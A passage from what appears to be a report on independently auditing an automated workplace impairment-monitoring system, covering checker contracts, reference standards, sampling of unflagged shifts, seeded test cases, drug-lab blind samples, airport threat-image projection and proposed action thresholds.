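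The checker needs access to the raw recordings, every score, the threshold that applied to each person at the time, and the software version. The checker also needs the staff roster from the payroll system, both to find anyone who was not scored and to draw a sample without asking the scoring system's operators to choose it. The 2026 bank guidance acknowledges that a vendor may withhold its code, data and methods, and relies in part on comparing the model's outputs with real outcomes. An employer should secure the right to make that comparison before signing the purchase contract, while the vendor still wants the sale.

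As in the silent trial, the sample should concentrate on shifts where misses are likely. Suppose 1,000 of the control room's 9,350 unflagged shifts come at the end of a run of nights, and these include 20 of the 40 misses. The checker examines 500 of those shifts and 500 of the other 8,350, using a perfect reference standard:

| Unflagged shifts | Examined | Misses the checker expects to find | Shifts that each finding represents |
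|---|---|---|---|
| End of a run of nights: 1,000 | 500 | 10 | 2 |
| All others: 8,350 | 500 | 1.2 | 16.7 |

The checker would expect to find about 11 misses, compared with four in a simple random sample of 1,000. The estimated total is still uncertain, because a few misses found among the other shifts can change it a lot. If the checker found ten misses in the night group and none elsewhere, the estimate would be 20, but two more elsewhere would raise it to 53. The report should therefore give a range, which pooling several months would narrow.

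The checker should choose the reference standard for judging impairment, because the vendor would prefer one on which its product does well. The people who decide whether someone was impaired must record their decision before anyone links it to the score.

**Power to suspend.** A checker who finds a serious fault needs the power to stop the employer from using the threshold. The contract should let the checker restore the last approved threshold or require a substitute, such as a supervisor's interview before each night shift. Switching off the whole system instead could make things worse, since setting A correctly flags 160 impaired people a month. The contract should also state what evidence justifies a suspension. One possible rule is to suspend the threshold if even the upper end of the confidence interval for sensitivity falls below the approved minimum, and to order more testing if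 only the central estimate does. The employer could appeal to the board, but the suspension would stand during the appeal.

An employer may refuse to give an outsider that power. If it does, it should at least accept that its board must answer an urgent warning within a few days, in a written reply signed by a named director.

The checker should send the report to the board, the workers' representatives and any regulator on the same day, on a date fixed in the contract. The employer may correct factual errors and attach a reply but may not edit the conclusions. The public version should give the method, the estimated misses and false alarms, and what the employer did about earlier findings. It should omit figures for small groups, because a table showing one impaired supervisor on the Tuesday night shift would identify that person.

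### Choosing a reference standard

No reference standard is perfect, and the best choice depends on how the system works. The costs in this table assume that two clinicians each spend 30 minutes on a case and that a performance test takes three minutes.

| Reference standard | Cost for 1,000 shifts | Main source of error | Remaining dependence on the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded clinical panel | 1,000 clinician hours | People who hide their condition; disagreement between clinicians | Visible signs that a camera also uses |
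| Separate performance test | 50 hours of staff time | Tired people who can concentrate briefly | High if the system is also a performance test |
| Incident records | Low if good records exist | Few incidents; impairment often goes unrecorded | Investigators may have seen the score |
| Another vendor's model | A licence fee and some staff time | Unknown until someone tests it locally | Similar sensors, training data or labels |

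The clinicians on a blinded panel examine people without knowing their scores or whether the system flagged them. They can consider illness, medicines and alcohol as well as fatigue, whereas no single performance test covers all of these. The panel's independence is easy to lose, for example if a supervisor's referral note mentions the flag.

A performance test is much cheaper, but employers may not expect how much its errors can inflate the count of missed impairments. Suppose the control room gives everyone a reference test that detects 90% of impaired people and correctly clears 95% of fit ones, and that its errors are unrelated to the system's. Among the unflagged shifts, the test would identify 36 of the 40 impaired people the system missed, but it would also wrongly label about 466 fit people as impaired. Among the flagged shifts, it would correctly label 144 people as impaired and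 wrongly label about 25.

The apparent sensitivity of the system is the share of people labelled impaired whom the system had flagged:

(144 + 25) / (144 + 25 + 36 + 466) ≈ 25%

The true sensitivity is 80%. The reference test is quite good by ordinary standards, but so few people are unfit that its false alarms far outnumber the real misses. Even if it cleared 99.5% of fit people, the apparent sensitivity would be only about 64%.

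If the checker knows the reference test's error rates, simple algebra can correct the result. Let x be the true number of misses among the 9,350 unflagged shifts. The test labels about 501.5 of those shifts impaired, so:

0.9x + 0.05(9,350 − x) = 501.5

This gives x = 40, but the correction is sensitive to small changes in the assumed error rate. If the checker believed that the test wrongly labels 5.4% of fit people instead of 5%, the same calculation would give about minus four misses, which is impossible.

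Using the panel as a second stage, after the performance test, is more reliable. In a random sample of 1,000 unflagged shifts, the test would pick out about 54 people, of whom four are actually impaired. The panel would examine those 54 along with 54 who passed, mixed together so that it could not guess the results. This would take 108 clinician hours instead of 1,000. The clinicians would still have to work nights, because the panel must see people soon after the test. The test will also miss some impaired people, and the 54 who passed are too few to measure how many.

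Both stages should use evidence that the system does not. If the system is a camera, a reaction-time test followed by a clinical examination is reasonable. If the system is a reaction-time test, sleep records or performance in a simulator would be a better first stage. The high pass rate among PHI Health's short sleepers is a reason not to use one reaction-time test to check another.

Incident records work better as a long-term check than as a monthly one, because a single employer has few incidents. The records are also independent of the system only if its results don't influence the investigation. An investigator who reads that the operator passed the fitness test may look for another cause, and the records will then not show it if the system passed someone who was unfit.

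Another vendor's model is the weakest standard because it may share the system's errors, and the overlap is hard to measure without one of the other standards. The FDIC version of the 2011 guidance treated a match between a model and a benchmark as evidence in the model's favour but warned that such a match could give false comfort. A second model is still useful for choosing cases. The checker could send the panel a sample of cases on which the two models disagree and some on which they agree.

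### Objections to an outside check

Few people understand all three of fatigue medicine, statistics and control-room work, so an employer can appoint a small panel instead of searching for one person who does. Employers in the same trade can share the panel. Much of the work, such as comparing a roster with a list of scores, needs care more than rare skills. But the few experts in a small field may have a conflict of interest, because they may hope for work from the vendors they assess. A shared panel's mistakes also affect every employer at once, so some members should come from outside the field.

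Confidentiality is a serious concern because the checker needs health data about people who have done nothing to prompt an inquiry. The checker can work with coded identities and give the employer only totals. US drug testing rules, according to the eCFR, set a precedent for limiting detail when a worker cannot provide a large enough specimen and an outside physician looks for a medical reason. The physician must explain the conclusion but may not include more about the worker's condition than is necessary to explain it.

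Even if the data is coded, a panel that examines an unflagged controller before a shift and finds them impaired cannot simply record a miss and let them start work. Staff must know this in advance, and those who feel unwell may then refuse to take part, which would make the system appear to miss fewer people than it does. Protecting staff pay after such a finding would reduce the incentive to refuse. The checker should also report the refusal rate.

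Outsiders may misjudge what the work requires. A physician who has never watched control room operators at 4 a.m. might mistake their practised calm for drowsiness. The 2011 bank guidance called for validators who knew the business well, and it allowed developers and users to do some of the validation as long as an independent party reviewed it critically. For a control room, the panel could include a former operator from another site, and current staff could explain the job. They should do so before the panel sees any cases, and the panel should judge the cases alone.

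The last objection is that extra layers dilute responsibility, because each reviewer may relax, believing someone else will catch the mistake. Suppose a single reviewer catches 80% of the system's errors. If a second reviewer joins and both relax until each catches only 50%, together they catch 75%, assuming their misses are independent. To beat the single reviewer, each must catch more than about 55%, or a higher share if they tend to miss the same errors.

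The remedy is to give each layer of review a different task and a named owner. The clinical reviewer is responsible for the decision about a person, the committee for the threshold, and the checker for the accuracy of the report. The 2026 bank guidance divides work in a similar way. According to the Federal Reserve, a bank's internal auditors generally evaluate whether model risk management is rigorous without repeating the validation. Clinical reviewers also shouldn't know which cases the checker will examine, so that they can't leave the difficult ones to someone else.

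### Who checks the checker?

If reviewers need a checker because they can fail, the checker seems to need one too, and so on. It is more promising to end the chain with people who have different interests and can obtain different evidence, even if they know less about fatigue, than to add more experts of the same kind, which would not solve the problem.

A **regulator** can demand records, compare employers and impose penalties. It is the best final check on misses, because nobody appeals them. But regulators can share an industry's assumptions, as the FAA shared Boeing's, and they can decide to look less often. In 2026, the NRC proposed to stop collecting annual fatigue reports, and bank guidance became looser. Many employers have no regulator required to examine fitness monitors.

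A **court** can order disclosure and let each side question the other's experts, which makes a one-sided report harder to defend. But it acts only when someone sues, and cases such as the naviHealth lawsuit take years. The law can also limit what a court may correct. For example, under the US transport rule, neither an arbitrator nor a state court can set aside the federal consequences of refusing a drug test.

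**Worker representatives** are present every day and can notice patterns that never get reported, such as a manager who sends exhausted people to the desk. The workers they represent suffer from false alarms and may also be hurt by an impaired colleague. But workers' complaints to them, like appeals, will mostly concern false alarms, so representatives would be a poor choice as the only people who can reopen a finding about misses.

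**Public reporting** cannot compel anyone to act, but it lets journalists, researchers and other employers look for errors that the official bodies missed. The report has to include enough detail for them to redo the calculations, as the FRA's account of its FAID threshold did. A statement that "independent experts found the system effective" is not enough.

An employer without a specialist regulator should at least combine publication with a role for worker representatives. Because the checker serves a fixed term, the employer can also have each new checker re-examine a random sample of the previous one's cases, including some unflagged people, using the stored recordings and the panel's original notes. Each checker would then know from the start that a successor with no stake in their conclusions would review their work. Between changes of checker, seeded cases could test the panel's judgment.

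## Testing whether reviewers catch the system's errors

Once a contract and a reference standard are in place, the checker can find out how often the clinical reviewers are right. Six measures help with this, but each is incomplete.

| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | The smallest number of wrong decisions the reviewers can have made | Which decisions were wrong |
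| Review times | Reviews too short to include an examination | Whether a longer review was any good |
| Comparison between reviewers | Reviewers who decide similar cases differently | An error that all of them share |
| Re-review of a random sample | How often another clinician disagrees | Who is right, unless a reference standard settles it |
| Sampling of unflagged shifts | Roughly how many impaired people the system misses | How well clinicians judge the flags they do see |
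| Seeded cases | How often a reviewer is right when the answer is known | Whether the reviewer does as well on real cases |

Override rates, review times and comparisons come almost free from existing records, so an employer may be tempted to use nothing else.

### What existing records can show

Under setting A, a perfect reviewer would overturn 490 of the 650 monthly flags, or 75%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, proposes comparing the override rate with the system's measured error rate. Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a system known to make errors is not reviewing it. The comparison also gives a minimum number of wrong decisions. If reviewers overturn 5% of flags, or about 33, they confirm at least 457 false alarms, even if every override is correct.

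| Override rate | Flags overturned | Fewest false alarms confirmed | Impaired people cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33 | 457 | 0 to 33 |
| 25% | 163 | 327 | 0 to 160 |
| 50% | 325 | 165 | 0 to 160 |
| 75% | 490 | 0 | 0 to 160 |
| 90% | 585 | 0 | 95 to 160 |

A low override rate is therefore strong evidence of a problem. A rate of 75% is only weak evidence of good work, because a reviewer who overturned 490 flags at random would also reach it, while clearing about 121 impaired people and confirming as many false alarms. A rate of 75% isn't the right target for every employer either. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the cautious reviewer described earlier, who overturned 39% of flags, did less harm than the one who overturned 65%. The expected rate also depends on the threshold. A perfect reviewer would overturn only 45% of flags under setting B, so a falling override rate may reflect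 a change in the system rather than in the reviewers.

Logs of review times can show which decisions were made too quickly. If the control room's procedure takes at least 15 minutes and half the decisions take under four, reviewers are skipping steps. Long times prove less, because a reviewer can leave a case open during a break. Comparing how long each reviewer takes to confirm and to override is more informative. Three minutes for a confirmation and 25 for an override would suggest that confirming is the default, although some confirmations are quick because the staff member being assessed is plainly exhausted.

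Ghanem also suggests tracking how often reviewers record a judgment before seeing the system's verdict, and how often the two differ. A reviewer who changed "fit" to "impaired" in 100 cases after seeing the score, and "impaired" to "fit" in two, would probably be deferring to it.

Comparing reviewers is fair only if they receive similar cases. A clinician who covers nights will see more impaired people, so the employer should assign flags at random among the clinicians on each shift. If three reviewers handle about 217 flags each and overturn about 75%, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 8 percentage points between two of them. A bigger gap needs an explanation, but as with the Indian airlines, it doesn't show who judged well. Reviewers can also agree without judging well, for example if all three confirm every flag.

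### Re-examining real decisions

The checker re-reviews decisions by picking flags at random and asking another clinician to judge them without seeing the score or the first decision. Clinicians could re-review many files to see whether the decisions followed from the recorded evidence, and re-examine a smaller number of people within minutes of the first review.

Disagreements are not a count of errors. Suppose two clinicians each judge 80% of people correctly and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

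0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

The two clinicians would disagree about 32% of the people they saw, even though they are equally good. Two clinicians who trusted the same misleading note would always agree, so the checker should send the blinded panel some agreements as well as the disagreements.

The checker should also sample overturned and confirmed flags separately. The reviewer who judged 80% of flagged people correctly overturned 424 flags, 32 of them wrongly, and confirmed 226, 98 of them wrongly. A sample of 50 from each group would contain about 4 wrongly overturned flags and 22 wrongly confirmed ones. But if wrongly overturning a flag is as bad as wrongly confirming 20, the 32 wrongly overturned flags do over six times as much harm as the 98 wrongly confirmed ones. Most of the sample should therefore come from the overturned flags, where errors are rarer and do more harm. The checker must choose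 the sample, unlike in the transport rule's 5% re-review, where the office under review chooses its own forms.

**Unflagged shifts** need a separate sample. The 9,350 unflagged shifts contain 40 misses, so a random 500 would include about two. The chance of finding none is:

(1 − 40/9,350)^500 ≈ 12%

The exact figure is 11%, since the checker doesn't pick the same shift twice. A sample with no misses is therefore poor evidence that the system works. Even with 56 misses a month, about one sample in 20 would contain none. If misses doubled to 80, about one sample in five would still contain two or fewer.

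Over a year, the checker would examine 6,000 unflagged shifts and expect to find about 26 misses. Assuming a perfect reference standard, that would put the monthly number of misses between 26 and 59. Concentrating the sample on the ends of night runs, as the checker's contract does, would give a better estimate for the same effort. This sample tests the governance reviewers more than the clinicians, because the committee approved the threshold that left these staff unflagged.

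### Seeded cases

A seeded case gives the checker a known answer to compare with the reviewer's decision. The control room's seeded cases need to include flags on both fit and impaired people. If they included only flags on fit people, a reviewer who overturned every flag would score 100%.

Seeding test cases is easiest where clinicians review by file or video. The checker can reuse recordings of past cases that the panel has settled, after changing the identifying details. For reviews in person, a rested volunteer could report to the clinician as if the system had flagged them. Nobody should put an impaired person on duty for a test, but a volunteer who had stayed awake overnight could play the impaired worker while off duty and get a lift home afterwards. Someone outside the review team must know which cases are tests, so that no volunteer gets a stand-down on their record.

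A reviewer's score is imprecise when it rests on few test cases. A reviewer who catches 42 of 60 seeded false flags scores 70%, but the true catch rate could be roughly 57% to 80% (95% interval). A colleague who catches 48 may be no better, since the interval for the difference runs from 5 points worse to 25 points better. If the checker added 33 seeded cases a month, or 5% of the real queue, and split them evenly among three reviewers, each would take five to six months to reach 60. The team's combined catch rate would be usable much sooner.

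The whole programme takes about 121 clinician hours a month, on top of the 325 spent on real flags. At 30 minutes each, the 33 seeded cases take about 17 hours and the 100 re-reviews take 50. Examining 500 unflagged shifts with a performance test followed by the panel takes about 54 more.

Ghanem predicts that at high volumes a careful audit of a sample catches more errors than having someone approve every decision. Ghanem reports no experiment, and would allow sampling only for actions that are reversible or have a reliable independent check, within limits set in advance. An employer could apply the idea by upholding every flag automatically, protecting the flagged person's pay and auditing a sample. It should not clear people automatically, because nobody can undo an accident.

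### Blind samples in drug laboratories

Nuclear plants have used seeded cases for years to test the laboratories that analyse workers' urine. Under eCFR's *Blind performance testing*, a supplier prepares a batch of samples with known contents, and a certified laboratory confirms the contents before anyone uses the batch. The plant's collector then puts fictional initials on a sample bottle, fills in the standard federal form and sends the sample by the usual route, so the laboratory's staff can't tell it from a worker's. The plant compares the reported result with the known one.

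After the first 90 days with a laboratory, a plant must send blind samples equal to 1% of its specimens each quarter, up to 100, or ten samples if that is more. The mix is roughly as follows:

| Share of blind samples | Contents | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | A drug, normally at 150 to 200% of the cutoff | Detection of clear positives |
| 10% | A drug at 130 to 155% of the cutoff | False negatives near the cutoff |
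| 20% | Adulterated, diluted or substituted urine | Detection of cheating |
| 10% | No drug | False positives |

Including samples near the cutoff is worth copying, because a reviewer may recognize every obvious case and still fail on the difficult ones. The overall mix of samples would not suit the control room, because a plant that sends ten samples a quarter sends only one that could reveal a false positive, whereas three-quarters of the flags under setting A are false alarms.

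The scheme also does not test the human reviewer. The collector must mark the medical review officer's copy of the form to show that the sample is a test, so the physician who reviews the results knows this even though the laboratory does not. An employer that copied the scheme without changing this step would test its scoring system but not its clinicians.

In 2022, blind samples produced three unexpected results that plants reported, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fitness for Duty Programs* (2023). In two, the laboratory's measurement of a marijuana by-product was more than 30% away from the target, once because calibration material had deteriorated and once through random variation. The third was a false negative, which occurred because a data entry operator had entered the code for the standard set of drugs when the sample contained an opioid from an expanded set. Because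 the sample passed through every step, it revealed a mistake that an examination of the laboratory's scientists would have missed.

Plants also benefit from sharing laboratories. Suppose a laboratory overlooks one borderline sample in ten. A plant that sends one such sample a quarter has a 10% chance of noticing the problem that quarter, but if 50 plants each send one, the chance that at least one of them notices is over 99%. The NRC notes that a fault at one laboratory generally affects many plants' programmes. The control room's clinicians work for one employer, so the checker there can't rely on other employers' tests and needs more seeded cases per reviewer.

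#### Why the transport rules dropped them

Transport employers have not had to send blind samples since January 2018. Explaining this rule change in the eCFR, the Department of Transportation (DOT) wrote that more than 25 years of blind samples had revealed no false positives. DOT wanted to spare employers the cost, and relied instead on federal inspections, quarterly proficiency tests and the worker's right to a retest. It had earlier cut the required share of blind samples from 3% to 1% without any known harm.

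Of the 25 comments on the proposal to end blind-sample tests of laboratories, 15 supported it and ten opposed it. Opponents pointed out that the Department of Transportation (DOT) had given no figures for false negatives, which could also endanger safety. Some thought laboratories might become less careful without the tests. DOT's *Part 40 Final Rule* (2017) also added four opioids to the drugs tested, and some commenters wanted blind samples to continue while laboratories began testing for them.

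DOT called the concerns about false negatives and laxer laboratories speculative. It wrote that no laboratory or sample manufacturer had supplied data on false negatives, and that a faulty or expired sample could explain any that occurred. But the old rule may be one reason DOT had no data. As reprinted in AlcoPro's *What happens if the laboratory reports a result different from that expected*, it required an employer that received a false negative to have the laboratory find the reason. The paragraph on false negatives did not require the employer to inform DOT, although employers did have to report false positives.

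Nuclear plants' blind samples still reveal false negatives at laboratories with the same federal certification, so the objection looks stronger than DOT acknowledged. This doesn't prove that transport tests had the same fault, because nuclear plants sometimes order different tests, as in the 2022 case. DOT had good evidence that laboratories rarely report false positives, but much less evidence on how often they report false negatives.

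### Fictional weapons in airport X-rays

Airports use seeded cases to test baggage screeners. Threat-image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1 to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the image again without it. The system records the share of fictional items each screener detects.

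Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these projections, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. About 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images weren't too easy. That is enough for a rough first sorting, but they recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a score has consequences for an individual.

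Their data fitted a standard formula, in which r₁ is the reliability of a test and r₂ is the reliability of one k times as long:

r₂ = kr₁ / (1 + (k − 1)r₁)

Solving for k gives:

k = r₂(1 − r₁) / (r₁(1 − r₂))

Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.8 takes about 1.7 times as many projections, or about 170, and reaching 0.9 takes about 390. At 11 seeded cases a month, a clinician would need about 16 months to reach 0.8 and almost three years to reach 0.9. These numbers would change if clinicians differ from each other more or less than screeners do, but an employer should be slow to punish anyone based on a few months' scores.

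The scores also appear to reflect real performance, since they predicted the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Earlier evidence was less consistent. Buser and colleagues cite a 2017 study that found a correlation of 0.31 between the two kinds of test in one analysis and no correlation in a second data set.

It is less clear whether projection makes screeners better at finding real weapons. It plausibly could, because people overlook rare targets more often, fictional weapons make targets less rare, and immediate feedback may improve motivation. But Buser and colleagues present this improvement as an aim of the technology, and their study tested whether the scores are a good measure, not how much projection raises detection. An employer can therefore justify seeded cases as a way to measure reviewers, but should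 not count on them to improve attention. The argument about rare targets also hardly applies to setting A, where clinicians see plenty of both fit and impaired people. It would matter more with a very accurate system, because reviewers might stop looking for its rare false alarms.

### How the tests can be defeated

**Recognisable cases.** In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated how realistic 600 projected images were. After correction for how the researchers had chosen the images, 34% showed a badly placed item or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These flaws affected 65% of images with the weapon among loose items in a tray, but 8% of those with it in a bag. Screeners might learn to look for such flaws instead of weapons.

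Suppose a clinical reviewer recognizes 34% of seeded cases as tests and gets all of those right, but catches only 60% of the rest. The measured catch rate would be 74% (0.34 + 0.66 × 0.6). A test can be useful even if it isn't fully realistic, since projection scores still predicted results on covert tests in the study by Buser and colleagues. But a checker should try to measure how often reviewers recognize tests, for instance by asking them at the end of the year to pick out the test cases and comparing their guesses with chance.

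Reviewers can also recognize tests by their timing. The NRC's 2026 proposal warns that workers at small sites can infer the pattern of random drug tests, and would require those sites to join a larger pool run by an outside administrator. Three clinicians who receive a seeded case every Monday will also notice the pattern. The checker should randomize the timing and keep the schedule from the clinicians' managers.

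A manager who knows that a perfect reviewer would overturn 75% of flags may make that figure a target. A reviewer who is 40 overrides short at the end of the month can then clear 40 flagged people without examining them, and about ten of those people would be impaired. The checker should use override rates to decide which cases to re-examine, and the employer should not use them to set pay or rank staff.

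**Cases generated by the system under review.** The vendor may offer to write the seeded cases with its own model or select them from the system's logs. These cases tend to include mistakes the system can already detect, such as those with scores close to the threshold, and omit its high-confidence mistakes. Reviewers could do well on such a test and still accept most of the system's real errors.

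To test this, Ghanem proposes dividing the rate at which a reviewer accepts the system's own errors by the rate at which the reviewer accepts seeded ones. The reviewer who caught 42 of 60 seeded false flags accepted the other 30%. If the panel finds that the same reviewer accepts 60% of real false flags, the ratio is 2, which means that either the seeded cases are too easy or the reviewer tends to be wrong about the same people as the system. A ratio near 1 would give the checker more reason to trust the seeded results. The seeded cases should come from the panel's past findings or from volunteers, and Ghanem recommends keeping test sets secret and changing them regularly.

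### Results that should trigger action

Some existing rules set consequences for failing a test. Riz à Porta and colleagues report that at many airports, under EU rules, a screener who falls below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass an image test before resuming work. According to the eCFR, laboratories in a US accreditation programme must resolve unsatisfactory proficiency tests to keep their accreditation.

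Under eCFR's *Reporting requirements*, a nuclear plant must tell the NRC within 24 hours of discovering a false positive on a blind sample. It must report most other testing errors, including a false negative on a blind sample, within 30 days of completing its investigation. An employer that considers a miss as bad as 20 false alarms should treat wrong clearances as more urgent than false alarms.

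The test case may be wrong. Under the federal guidelines in J. J. Keller's *Blind Samples Submitted by an Agency*, the medical review officer first asks the supplier and the collector whether they made a mistake. If there is no obvious reason for the result, the officer notifies the agency and the responsible cabinet secretary, who investigates. A checker should likewise confirm the answer to a seeded case before blaming the reviewer, but should do so within a few days so that nobody can avoid a bad result by disputing it indefinitely.

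None of these rules covers clinicians who review fitness flags. The triggers below are proposals for the control room, and an employer should agree on its own version before the first test.

| Result | Proposed response |
|---|---|
| A reviewer's whole 95% interval is below the minimum for either kind of seeded case | Retrain the reviewer, and have a colleague co-sign decisions until the reviewer passes a new set |
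| Only the reviewer's central estimate is below the minimum | Add more seeded cases, without a penalty |
| A reviewer clears a seeded impaired person | Within 24 hours, tell the reviewer's supervisor; re-examine anyone the reviewer cleared who is still on duty |
| Half or more of the reviewers fail on the same kind of case | Commission an outside review of their time, information and procedures |
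| 4 to 8 misses in 500 random unflagged shifts | Examine another 500 |
| 9 or more misses in 500 | Suspend the threshold and restore the last approved one |
| Reviewers accept real errors at least twice as often as seeded ones | Replace the seeded cases; commission an outside review if the gap remains |
| Someone leaks test cases, alters records or blocks the checker's access | Inform the board and commission an outside review |

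The minimums should reflect how many times worse the committee considers clearing an impaired person than keeping a fit person off duty. Suppose it requires reviewers to overturn at least 50% of seeded false flags and keep at least 95% of seeded impaired people off duty. The reviewer who caught 42 of 60 false flags easily meets the first requirement. If the same reviewer kept 52 of 60 impaired people off duty, the interval would be about 76% to 93%, entirely below 95%, and the reviewer would need retraining. A combined score of 94 out of 120 would not show that the reviewer cleared too many impaired people, which is the more dangerous weakness.

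The limits for unflagged shifts assume that the committee tolerates at most 70 misses a month. Four misses in a sample of 500 suggest about 75 a month, so they lead to extra sampling. Immediate suspension requires nine, the lowest count at which the 95% interval lies entirely above 70. If the true number stayed at 40 a month, about one monthly sample in six would lead to unnecessary extra sampling, and almost none to suspension. If it doubled to 80, about six in ten would lead to extra sampling, but only about three in 100 to immediate suspension. The checker should therefore also add up the results of successive months and recalculate the limits for the larger sample each time.
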